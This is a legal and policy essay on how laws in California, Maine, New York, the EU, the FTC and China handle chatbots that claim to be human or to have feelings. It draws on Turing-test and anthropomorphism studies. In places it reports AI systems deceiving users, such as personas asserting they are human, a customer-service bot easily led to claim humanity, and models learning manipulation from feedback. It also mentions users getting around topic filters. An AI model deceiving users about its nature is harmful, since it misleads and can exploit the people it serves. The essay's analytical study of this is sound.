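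At another company, nobody wrote such a line, but when testers asked the persona 100 sincere questions, it claimed to be human in 30 of its answers. The product manager read the test report and launched the persona anyway. The company didn't want to mislead anyone but knew that it would, and the report and launch approval would prove that it knew. Nevada's 2025 law on mental health chatbots covers this state of mind. According to Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, it forbids providers from "knowingly causing or programming" a chatbot to suggest that it can provide professional mental health care. Knowledge alone is probably not enough under Section 17941, which requires an intent to mislead and a further purpose.

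Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. For example, an engineer might warn in a message that personas tend to stop the model from admitting that it is an AI, and a manager might cancel the tests anyway to meet a launch date. The message and the canceled test plan would be evidence of recklessness.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent without knowing of the risk. Proving it largely means showing that the company's files lack something, such as any test of how the persona answers this question, and that a competent company would have run one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and notes that MIT researchers have automated part of it. As such tests become cheaper, it becomes harder to excuse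 a company that runs none.

The committee's analysis also describes how the magazine WIRED tested a customer-service bot from Bland AI in 2024, using a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but users could easily get it to claim that it was human. Those instructions would help the company deny direct intent. After WIRED published its article, however, the company could hardly deny knowing what the bot might do. A company may therefore become culpable for an unchanged product from the date it learns what the product might do.

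### Objective or effect in the EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans manipulative AI systems that meet four conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques." It must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

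"Purposefully" sounds like a requirement of intent, while "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't necessary. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices lean toward the second reading. They say a system can use manipulative techniques that its provider didn't intend, for example because it learned them from its training data or because manipulation earned it better ratings from the people whose feedback trained it. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intended, but it protects providers where the distortion comes from outside factors they could not control or reasonably foresee.

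The harm condition limits this ban much as the intent requirement limits California's. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider factors such as its severity, how it accumulates and how vulnerable the affected people are. Embarrassment at having chatted with a machine would not qualify. One of the guidelines' examples of a harmful case is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone.

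### The phone agent, the persona and the lonely companion

The phone agent in case A books an appointment in a human voice and says only true things. A claim under section 17941 would probably fail at the first condition, because a phone call is hardly an online account. Even if the agent worked on a website, the claim would be hard to win, because the agent doesn't lie about the appointment. Intent is also unclear. The Assembly committee quotes a report on a voice demonstration by the startup Sesame AI, whose simulated breaths and stumbles "are intentional." But a company can deliberately make a voice sound natural because customers dislike robotic speech, without wanting anyone to think it is human. Article 5(1)(a) would not apply either, because the person gets the appointment they wanted and suffers no significant harm. The EU covers this case with its separate duty to disclose.

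The persona in case B does lie, and here the false identity is also the content of the message. But if the user was asking for help with an essay, section 17941 does not apply, because no sale or vote is involved. If the persona was selling something, the outcome depends on what is in the files, and a notice at the top of the screen might protect the operator anyway. In the EU, the outcome depends on what the user did next. The harm condition could be met if the user skipped the hospital because "a nurse" said the pain was harmless, but not if the user merely felt foolish.

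In case C, a companion tells a user who knows it is software that it was lonely without them. California's bot statute cannot apply, whether the user is 40 or 14, because the user is not mistaken about the companion's artificial identity. A broader intent rule that covered false claims about feelings would also be flawed, because a person intends to deceive only if they think the claim is false or at least do not believe it. A founder who sincerely believes the company's companion is sentient would therefore have a complete defense, while a skeptical founder selling the identical product would be liable.

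Article 5(1)(a) can apply to case C because it does not depend on what the founder believes. A regulator would need to show that remarks about loneliness, perhaps over months, impaired the user's judgment and led to something like heavy spending or self-harm. A single remark would not be enough. For the 14-year-old, a neighboring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age may be easier to apply, though it also requires significant harm.

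### Fair blame and rewarded ignorance

The first argument for intent rules is fairness. Calling a company a deceiver is a serious accusation, and most people would reserve it for one that lied on purpose. A designer who tests carefully and still misses an odd failure has not acted like a manager who ordered the persona to say "yes." The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a related argument about resources, calling those who intend to mislead "arguably the priority targets for regulation."

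Intent rules also exclude fiction and harmless automation. EFF objected that the original bill would have covered bots made for parody or art, and that requiring people to prove an account was human would have exposed anonymous speakers. Both concerns support the free-speech case for narrow rules. An intent rule can also be easy to apply when a company has written down an instruction to lie, since one line in a system prompt may prove most of the case.

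But modern chatbots can mislead people without any such line. Babel and colleagues observe that designers often treat humanlike features as a matter of looks, or as "nice to have," without acknowledging their effect on users. They define deception as a deliberate act, yet they also apply the term to humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces some false claims to products designed to maximize engagement, whose safeguards are often too weak to stop a bot from misrepresenting itself. A team can pursue engagement without discussing whether users should believe that the bot is human.

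An intent rule can also reward ignorance. The company that tested its persona 100 times created the best evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by not testing. Courts partly address this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The engineer's warning and the canceled tests might meet that standard, but a startup that never thought about the question would not. Since the evidence is inside the company, a regulator without the power to demand records may never learn whether the company knew, avoided finding out, or never considered the question.

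The distinction hardly matters to users, because someone who asked case B's persona a sincere question is equally misled in all four companies. This is a strong reason not to make intent the only basis for liability, at least when an AI claims to be human, which a company can test for and correct at little cost. Requiring intent still makes sense for the most serious accusations and for people, such as hobbyist authors, who cannot run a testing program.

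A drafter who wants to keep a knowledge requirement could make knowledge easier to prove. The original 2018 bill would have let users report suspected bots to large platforms and given the platforms 72 hours to investigate and respond. EFF argued that platforms cannot reliably tell bots from humans and that trolls would file false reports to silence their opponents. Those objections apply to platforms judging strangers' accounts, but a chatbot's operator already knows that its product is software. If a user reported that a persona claims to be human, the operator could check by reading the transcript. An operator that then left the persona unchanged past a deadline could not claim it didn't know. The law would also have to require an easy way to file these reports, or operators could avoid learning about the claims by not providing one.

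## Rules that turn on whether people are misled

An effect-based rule applies if a system misleads people or is likely to, whatever the company intended. It applies equally to a manager who ordered a persona to claim it was human and a startup that never tested its persona. Drafters have to decide whose beliefs count, how many people must be at risk of error, and what the error must be about.

### The federal standard

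The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it would treat a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

Because the test is whether people are likely to be misled, the agency does not have to show that anyone actually was. It also judges the overall impression, quoting a court's phrase, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." A chat agent's human name, photograph and typing pauses would therefore be judged together, even if none of them is a claim. A product's appearance alone can mislead, and a seller who does not correct the false impression is responsible for it.

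The word "reasonably" protects companies from eccentric readings. The FTC's example is Danish pastry, which a few people may believe comes from Denmark. But misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, even if most customers understood. If a company targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. Intent can still serve as evidence, because the FTC presumes that consumers were reasonable if they understood a message the way the company meant it.

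A false belief can be material even if it costs no one money. The FTC cites a legal treatise on the "sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. If someone confides in a free app only because they think it is a person, the false belief has changed what they did.

The agency can often establish what an advertisement means by reading it. But it once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its staff had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A case against a companion app that never claims to be human could fail for the same reason.

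### Maine and California

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies this approach to chatbots in a single sentence. It forbids using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice under the state's general consumer law. The mattress shop's agent Maria, who gave correct prices under a human name, would probably escape California's bot statute but not Maine's, which applies regardless of intent or whether the rest of the conversation was true.

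California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), similarly requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give notice if a reasonable person interacting with it "would be misled to believe" that they are interacting with a human. "Would" is stronger than Maine's "may," and a defendant could argue that it refers to the typical user and not to a minority. A plaintiff could answer that California courts, applying the state's older advertising laws, ask whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled.

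The trigger also leaves open what this imagined person has already seen. If a court counted the required notice itself, the duty would disappear as soon as the operator performed it, so the sensible reading leaves that notice out. It is less clear whether to count an app name that includes "AI" or advertisements that describe a virtual friend. The operator has to make this judgment first, and if it guesses wrong, each injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Since a notice costs almost nothing, a careful operator would give one without first studying what people believe.

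### When an AI is obvious

The EU's AI Act sets the opposite default. A provider that claims the exception for obvious AI must show that it applies, so any doubt counts against the provider. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff would normally have to prove that the trigger was met.

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on July 20, 2026, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

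Paragraphs 42 to 45 of the July text of the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) explain the exception. They use the "average consumer" from EU consumer law, whom the provider defines in two steps. The provider first identifies the audience, including people it did not target but could reasonably expect. It then asks how informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. Children, elderly people or people with disabilities in the audience lower the expected level, while a closed professional audience can raise it. The audience's language, culture and familiarity with AI also matter.

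Under paragraph 45, providers should read the exception narrowly, because it takes away people's right to be informed. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognize one when they meet it. A realistic voice or a human profile picture makes it less obvious that a system is AI, while visible mechanical parts make it more obvious. The exception applies only when there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the audience.

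The examples follow that approach. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for properly trained staff, and diagnostic software for trained health professionals. It also covers AI in a home appliance that only helps operate the appliance, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. It does not cover helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for a human's, realistic avatars in virtual reality, or a robotic pet that closely resembles the animal. The pet is a surprising example because nobody would mistake it for a human. It implies that the duty concerns any failure to recognize an AI, including mistaking a robot dog for a real one.

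The guidelines are stricter than the phrase "average person" suggests. If a system is open to the general public, including vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception. Even the game characters qualify only if their nature is obvious to all users. The exception therefore has little practical value for a mass-market chatbot, because the result depends largely on the least observant users the provider can foresee. Separately, under consumer law, the fact that a paid companion runs on AI may be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose before the contract, however obvious it is.

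### New York's credulous minor

New York's S9051B explicitly protects the least skeptical users. Under the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), a capacity or tendency to deceive even "credulous and unthinking minors" is enough. Before 1983, a "capacity to deceive" was also enough for the FTC, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning explains. An appeals court had described the public that the FTC Act protects as including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous." Critics of the standard that replaced this test in 1983 complained that it would make deception harder to prove. New York has restored the earlier test for children, and judges will have precedents to draw on because the state's courts already use nearly the same words in civil fraud cases brought by the attorney general.

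Suppose 200 thirteen-year-olds use an AI companion and eight of them conclude that it has feelings. Under the FTC's standard, a company could dismiss that 4 percent by comparing them to the people who think Danish pastry comes from Denmark. New York's attorney general could reply that those eight are the children described in the state's statute.

This is defensible because gullible children most need protection and a company can build a plainer product for them. But some child will misunderstand almost anything, including "I'm happy to help," and no operator can test its product on the most credulous minor in the state. California considered a less extreme standard. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 required operators to assess, among other harms, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer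 Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A reasonable child is easier to mislead than a reasonable adult, but courts and survey researchers can still describe one.

| Rule | Whose belief counts | Required effect | What the belief is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC standard | A consumer acting reasonably, or a reasonable member of a targeted group | Likely to mislead | Anything material to the consumer |
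| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer | May mislead | Whether a human is replying |
| California's SB 243 | A reasonable person | Would mislead | Whether a human is replying |
| EU exception | An average member of the foreseeable audience | Notice owed unless there is almost no doubt | Whether the system is an AI |
| New York's S9051B | Minors, including credulous ones | Capacity or tendency to deceive | The companion's mechanical and non-sentient nature |

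### Whether people can tell

How often the triggers in Maine and California apply depends partly on whether people can recognize an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Alan Turing's 1950 test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators picked it 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

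One interrogator was 87 percent sure that GPT-4.5 was the human, because it had "human vibes" while the real person had "human imitation vibes." Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy, which is awkward for the EU's approach to audiences. Being well informed may not help much when the text is the only clue. The Commission's examples of obvious AI are still sound, because they rest mostly on context. A developer who opens a coding assistant expects software, even if they couldn't identify it from its style.

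The 73 percent figure does not mean that GPT-4.5 would mislead 73 percent of its users. The interrogators knew that one partner was a machine and had to choose even if they were unsure. Ordinary users are less suspicious, which makes mistakes more likely, but they also see product names and notices, which make mistakes less likely. Even the version without a persona had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, so the experiment did not test an ordinary assistant, though it does show that the operator's instructions can make a large difference to the result. Newer models can probably imitate people at least as well as GPT-4.5.

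An earlier experiment shows why such figures need a comparison. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk to one partner and judge whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and ELIZA, a very simple program, 22 percent of the time. They judged actual humans to be human only 67 percent of the time. Some "human" verdicts are evidently guesses and are weak evidence about the product.

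Regulators might want to automate these judgments. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests language models as judges on 557 pairs of dialogues from the experiments with GPT-4.5. A good automated judge could screen many products cheaply, but its judgments would not be evidence of what people believe.

Voice seems to be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), none of the speech-to-speech systems tested passed as human. Synthetic voices reading scripts much like real conversations did better than most of those systems but worse than real people. Here experience did matter, more than demographics, and the study suggests that fooling listeners may get harder as the public becomes familiar with AI. These results date from February 2026, and the participants were trying to spot a machine, whereas a patient confirming an appointment is listening for the time and the address. A voice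 that scores well below a human can still mislead the significant minority that the FTC's standard requires.

### What a survey has to show

Suppose an attorney general suspects that an online shop's chat agent misleads customers with a human name and a photograph. A researcher shows 200 people a conversation with the agent as customers see it. A control group of 200 other people sees the same conversation with no photograph and with the label "AI assistant" in place of the name. The researcher asks both groups who or what wrote the replies, and offers "don't know" as an answer so that nobody has to guess.

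In the first group, 44 people (22 percent) answer that it was a human, compared with 12 (6 percent) in the control group. The name and photograph cannot explain those 12 mistakes, which may come from carelessness or from assuming that every shop employs people to answer customers. Subtracting 6 from 22 leaves a net figure of 16 percent, which estimates the share of people who would have understood if the original design had not misled them.

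With groups of this size, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 23 percent. Doubling each group to 400 people would cut the margin to about 4.7 points. The net figure also depends on what the control version contains. If the researcher had left the photograph in it, more people in that group would probably have answered "human," and the net figure would have been lower.

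US courts have accepted figures close to 16 percent. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), an appeals court upheld a finding that a tire advertisement was deceptive. The court was unwilling to overturn that finding if the advertisement misled 15 percent of buyers, or even 10. Companies can also sue each other for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. If an advertisement is literally false, the plaintiff needs no survey, but if it only implies something false, the plaintiff usually has to show that it misled a substantial part of the audience. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over a heartburn remedy, an appeals court accepted 15 percent as enough. In a 1983 trademark case about salad dressing, *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft*, a survey showing 7.6 percent confusion counted against the plaintiff.

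None of these decisions sets a fixed threshold, and judges give less weight to surveys with leading questions or poor controls. The chat agent's 16 percent would be respectable evidence under the FTC's standard or in Maine, though the defendant would point out that the true figure might be 9 percent. Under the EU's exception, the 22 percent would matter more than the 16 because the exception depends on whether it is obvious that the product is an AI, not on which feature hides it. A product that more than a fifth of viewers take for a human does not meet the standard of "almost no doubt."

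### The objection that companion users already know

The main objection to SB 243's trigger is that it will almost never apply to the products it was written for. People who download an AI companion generally choose it because it is an AI companion. They have seen its name and advertisements, and have often designed its face. If a reasonable person in their position would not think a human was replying, the clause does not require the operator to notify adult users, however attached they become.

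Defenders can reply that a trigger which doesn't apply does no harm, since people who already know the fact don't need a notice. They can also argue that knowledge may fade. A user who understood the product at first may begin to wonder, after hundreds of conversations, whether an employee sometimes takes over. The EU's guidelines address this by requiring a provider to design its system to disclose that it is an AI whenever the exchange suggests that the person is likely to be confused about it. SB 243 could support a similar reading, because it refers to a person "interacting with" the chatbot and not to someone who has just installed it.

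Some legislatures require disclosure whether or not anyone would be misled. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that Washington, Connecticut and New York's 2025 law require companion chatbots to disclose what they are at the start and at intervals. SB 243 itself requires disclosure to every user the operator knows is a minor. These rules are much easier to enforce because a regulator can check for the notice without surveying anyone.

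But removing the trigger only guarantees that users are told something most of them already know. The stronger reply is that the objection shows only that the laws test for the wrong belief, and a rule can still depend on whether people are misled. The Maine and California tests cover only the belief that a human is replying. The FTC's standard isn't limited to that belief, and a survey could measure whether companion users think the system misses them when they are away. A statute could use the same test for beliefs about feelings or attachment. Because nobody can prove those beliefs false, the statute would have to cover impressions that the operator has no basis for creating.

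### The tests applied to cases A, B and C

In case A, an agent with a human voice phones someone about an appointment and says nothing untrue. SB 243 does not apply, because a booking agent is not a companion. Whether Maine's law applies depends on who answers. A patient who pays for treatment and gets a call from a clinic's agent is probably a consumer, and the voice may mislead them. If a customer's own agent calls a hair salon, the law probably doesn't protect the receptionist, who is not acting as a consumer. The FTC would have to show that it matters to the patient whether the caller is a human or an AI, which is uncertain if they only want an appointment time. Europe has the simplest answer. A realistic voice keeps it from being obvious that the caller is an AI, so the agent must disclose that it is one and on whose behalf it is calling.

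In case B, a persona answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks whether it is a person. An effect test handles this well because the claim is express. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it needs no survey to establish what this one means. A notice at the top of the screen might not protect the operator, since the FTC has found that routine disclaimers may fail to cure a deceptive message. Maine's law is weaker here because a clear notice exempts the operator from the ban, and the statute does not specify whether a later denial cancels that exemption. The EU's guidelines require disclosure whenever a user asks about the system's nature. Utah also requires an answer in ordinary consumer transactions when the user makes a "clear and unambiguous request." Interrogators in the 2025 Turing test asked their partners directly whether they were human in 19 percent of games, so developers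 should expect the question.

Fiction complicates the case, but less than it would under an intent rule. If a user writing a detective story with the persona asks "Are you human?" in character, "yes" does not mislead a reasonable person in that position. A court would look at the whole conversation to decide whether the user had stopped speaking in character.

In case C, a companion tells a user, who knows it is software, that it was lonely without them. The triggers in Maine and California do not apply to the belief that it was lonely, and the EU's duty is satisfied once the user knows that the companion is an AI. The FTC's standard could reach the remark if a significant minority of reasonable adults took it literally and it affected their conduct, for instance by persuading them to renew a subscription. The operator would probably call it puffery, meaning exaggerated sales talk that ordinary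 consumers don't take seriously. That defense is plausible for a billboard slogan but weaker when a product designed to remember a user's problems makes the remark to that user alone.

To test this, a researcher could give one group the normal companion and another a version that never mentions loneliness or missing anyone. After a month, the researcher would survey both groups on whether the companion feels anything when they are away. Many adults already attribute some experience to ordinary chatbots, so many people in the second group might also say yes. If 30 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second did, the effect would be only 6 percentage points, and the operator could argue that its users would have believed this anyway.

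That argument would be much less useful in New York if the user were 14. The attorney general would have to show that the remark tends to deceive credulous minors about what the companion is, but not that it misled a substantial share of them. A 6 percent effect among teenagers could support that finding, and the transcript alone might too.

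## Rules that ban named design features

Design-feature rules name features or outputs that an AI system may not have. An operator breaks such a rule by offering one of them, even if no user is deceived, so a regulator can rely on a transcript without proving what the company intended or what its users believed. New York's S9051B has a long list of banned features, and California's SB 1119 covers much of the same ground with a less strict duty. The Associated Press reported that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said either approach could become a model for other states when their legislatures meet again in 2027.

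### New York's twelve features

Five of the twelve features concern what the chatbot is or how it relates to the user. Under the text on the New York State Senate's site, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. It may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that it is an authority figure. It may not present anything as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks. The five also include features that deceive minors about the companion's non-sentient nature, and any features the attorney general may add by regulation because they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

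Another three features can make the AI seem to care without making any claim about its nature. They are flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and the use of personal information from earlier conversations. The remaining four would be harmful even if the child fully understood what the chatbot was: promoting self-harm or drug use, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, and sexual content.

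The Future of Privacy Forum observed that New York's 2025 law treated asking emotional questions as one of the traits that define an AI companion, and that a year later the state listed the same behavior as unsafe for minors (cited in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A product that fits the older definition can therefore hardly avoid the newer ban.

The clause on human characters covers a lot of harmless fiction. Suppose a history app lets a 12-year-old interview Abraham Lincoln. The child knows that Lincoln is dead, but the app still breaches the clause unless it fits an exemption, because Lincoln was a real individual and a human. A talking dragon in an adventure game also needs an exemption because the dragon is alive.

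### Which chatbots the law covers

Legislators had a reason to extend S9051B beyond companions to general assistants. A RAND study cited in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss many of those conversations.

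Besides customer-service bots, the law exempts chatbots that operators offer solely for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. Both exemptions require that the chatbot be "unable to respond" on other topics. This condition is hard to meet for a product built on a general language model, which can discuss nearly anything. Operators restrict such models with instructions and filters, but users regularly get around them. If "unable" has its ordinary meaning, a math-tutoring chatbot loses its exemption when a student persuades it to write a love poem. A court might accept a serious effort to keep the chatbot on topic, but the statute contains no such standard.

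The exemption for a business's internal systems and employee productivity applies regardless of what topics the system discusses. A supermarket could give a 17-year-old cashier a chatty scheduling assistant that it could not offer to the same teenager as a customer.

### One bad sentence

The statute defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that produces one of the listed results "at any point" during an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. The operator would argue that an unexpected sentence is not a "design feature" because nobody designed it. The attorney general would answer that a language model generates every sentence by design, and that "at any point" would serve no purpose if only repeated behavior counted. An earlier version of the bill, New York State Senate print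 S9051-A, already contained "at any point," and legislators kept the phrase when they rewrote the definitions around it.

Suppose 50,000 New York teenagers each receive 20 replies a day from an assistant that produces a forbidden output once in every 100,000 replies. Of its million daily replies, ten break the law, or 3,650 a year. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the operator could owe about $91 million a year if each output is a violation, but at most $25,000 if providing the feature is a single violation. The statute does not define a violation, though it forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user," which suggests counting users. A court can impose less than the maximum, and probably would if the assistant complied with the law in 99.999 percent of its replies.

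### Results and reasonable measures

New York imposes what lawyers call a duty of result. The operator may not provide the listed features, and the statute has no defense for operators that tried to comply. A courier who promises delivery by noon has the same kind of duty, and breaks it if the parcel arrives at one o'clock, however bad the traffic was. A doctor, who promises competent treatment but not a cure, has only a duty of care, also called a duty of reasonable measures.

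California's SB 1119 (Chapter 190 of the state's 2026 statutes; final text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy) requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from "claiming" to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human." The same duty covers simulating romantic interest in the child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, and soliciting purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going.

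A New York case could rest on the sentence "I was lonely without you." In California, the prosecutor must also show that the operator's precautions were inadequate, which means examining its tests, filters and training. Civil penalties there are up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Counting by child avoids most of New York's uncertainty about what counts as one violation. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, although purely emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

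According to CalMatters, earlier versions of SB 1119 would have required operators to "ensure" that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of the harms the bill lists, and would have allowed punitive damages for injured children. Legislators removed both provisions.

In 2025, California had tried another approach with AB 1064, which would have forbidden companies to make a companion available to children if it was "foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). The bill would have regulated the decision to release a product, before any child had seen a bad output. But a language model is foreseeably capable of producing almost any sentence, so a strict reading would have kept nearly all companions from children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In a message reproduced by the California Legislature, he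 called the targeted interactions abhorrent but wanted an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether." Connecticut's 2026 ban on harmful companion behavior also uses a foreseeability test, so its courts will have to decide how likely a bad output must be to count as foreseeable.

Washington's rule covers a narrower subject but protects adults as well as children. Operators must stop an AI companion from representing itself as human to any user. In the bill, ESSB 5984, this was a duty to take reasonable measures.

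The GUARD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, is harder to classify. It would require a company's chatbots to be "programmed to ensure" that they don't claim to be human. "Ensure" suggests a duty of result, but "programmed" suggests that the company has done its duty once it has written suitable instructions, even if the model sometimes doesn't follow them. The phrase also fits the technology badly, because engineers don't program a language model's answers line by line. Drafters should forbid the claim itself if they want a duty of result, or require "reasonable measures" if they want a duty of care.

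A duty of result is easier to justify for false claims to be human than for flattery. The true answer to "Are you human?" never changes, so a company can ask its product the question thousands of times before launch. It can also run a second program that checks replies for a false "yes." Rare failures would remain, but a statute could give the operator a short period to fix them before penalties apply. Nobody can test for flattery in the same way, because "great work" is flattery for a careless essay and a fair comment on a good one. A duty of result for flattery would push companies to remove praise altogether.

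### China bans the role

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the impact of the draft, which the government published at the end of 2025, would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the services outside its scope, including customer service, work assistants and education, as long as they involve no such interaction. A math tutor in China could therefore lose its exemption if it comforted the same student every evening, but would not lose it by writing one poem.

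The measures forbid companies to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers may not cater to users of any age so excessively that it induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, and may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but the measures do not forbid a chatbot to claim feelings.

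A ban on roles is easy to check, since an app's own advertising is evidence of a breach if it offers a "virtual girlfriend" to a 15-year-old. But a company could easily evade the ban by calling the same character a study buddy. The regulator would then have to rely on the rule on dependence, which would require evidence about the user's life outside the app.

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their general chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, on the day the rules took effect. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, can hardly explain their decision, but authorities can also order a company to stop providing a service. Some users then moved to other companion apps, and ByteDance let Doubao's users transfer their data to a sister app called Maoxiang. Removing companions from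 general assistants therefore separated the two kinds of product but did not end demand for companions.

### Which features change what people believe

A legislature should have some evidence that a feature misleads people before banning it for that reason. Researchers can test this by giving two groups chatbots that differ only in that feature. Few experiments isolate a single feature this way, and most of them involve adults.

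The evidence is strongest for human personas. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, giving GPT-4.5 a persona roughly doubled the share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human.

A voice can also make a system seem more human. In four experiments reported in *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016), people read or heard the same words and judged whether a human or a computer had created them. Listeners were more likely than readers to infer a human, but the effect disappeared when the speech lacked natural changes in pace and intonation. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and that called itself either "I" or "the system." People who heard the answers saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more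 accurate. The word "I" had less effect, raising ratings of accuracy and lowering ratings of risk in only one of the contexts tested. An experiment with this many participants can also detect differences too small to matter to a court.

Among studies of expressed emotion, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the belief closest to the one New York and California want to prevent. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, 123 people read 99 passages from conversations with the model Claude 3 Opus and judged how conscious the AI seemed. It seemed more conscious in passages where it expressed its own emotions or reflected on its own thinking, and less conscious in passages heavy with knowledge. The study is small, and its participants read excerpts without talking to the model. The passages also differed in many ways, so the statistical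 analysis is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that adds or removes one sentence.

Memory has had a different effect. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), 169 people discussed their flossing habits with a chatbot over three weeks and found it more intelligent and engaging if it referred to what they had said before. That could support a rule on engagement, but it doesn't show that anyone thought the chatbot cared about them.

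These studies isolate features, whereas real chatbots combine them over many messages. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used a program to play the user in conversations with leading models and counted 14 kinds of human-like behavior. The models mostly used first-person pronouns and tried to build a relationship, for instance through empathy and validation. Most of the behaviors first appeared only after several exchanges, so an examiner who asks a chatbot one question at a time will miss them. The team then had 1,101 people talk to chatbots and confirmed that these behaviors predicted how human-like users found the system. This validates the behaviors as a group but does not show which ones a legislature should ban.

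In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and ran trials with 3,532 people, some lasting a month. People who used the relationship-seeking versions saw the AI as relatively more like a friend than a tool. Participants' general beliefs about AI consciousness also shifted over the month. The results provide good support for regulating relationship-building as a pattern, but little evidence about the effect of any single phrase.

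| Feature | Evidence about beliefs | New York's rule for minors | California's rule for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persona | Large effect on who passes as human | Bans it, even in fiction | Covers claims to be human |
| Expressed emotion | Makes text seem more conscious | Bans suggesting human emotions | Covers claims to be capable of emotion |
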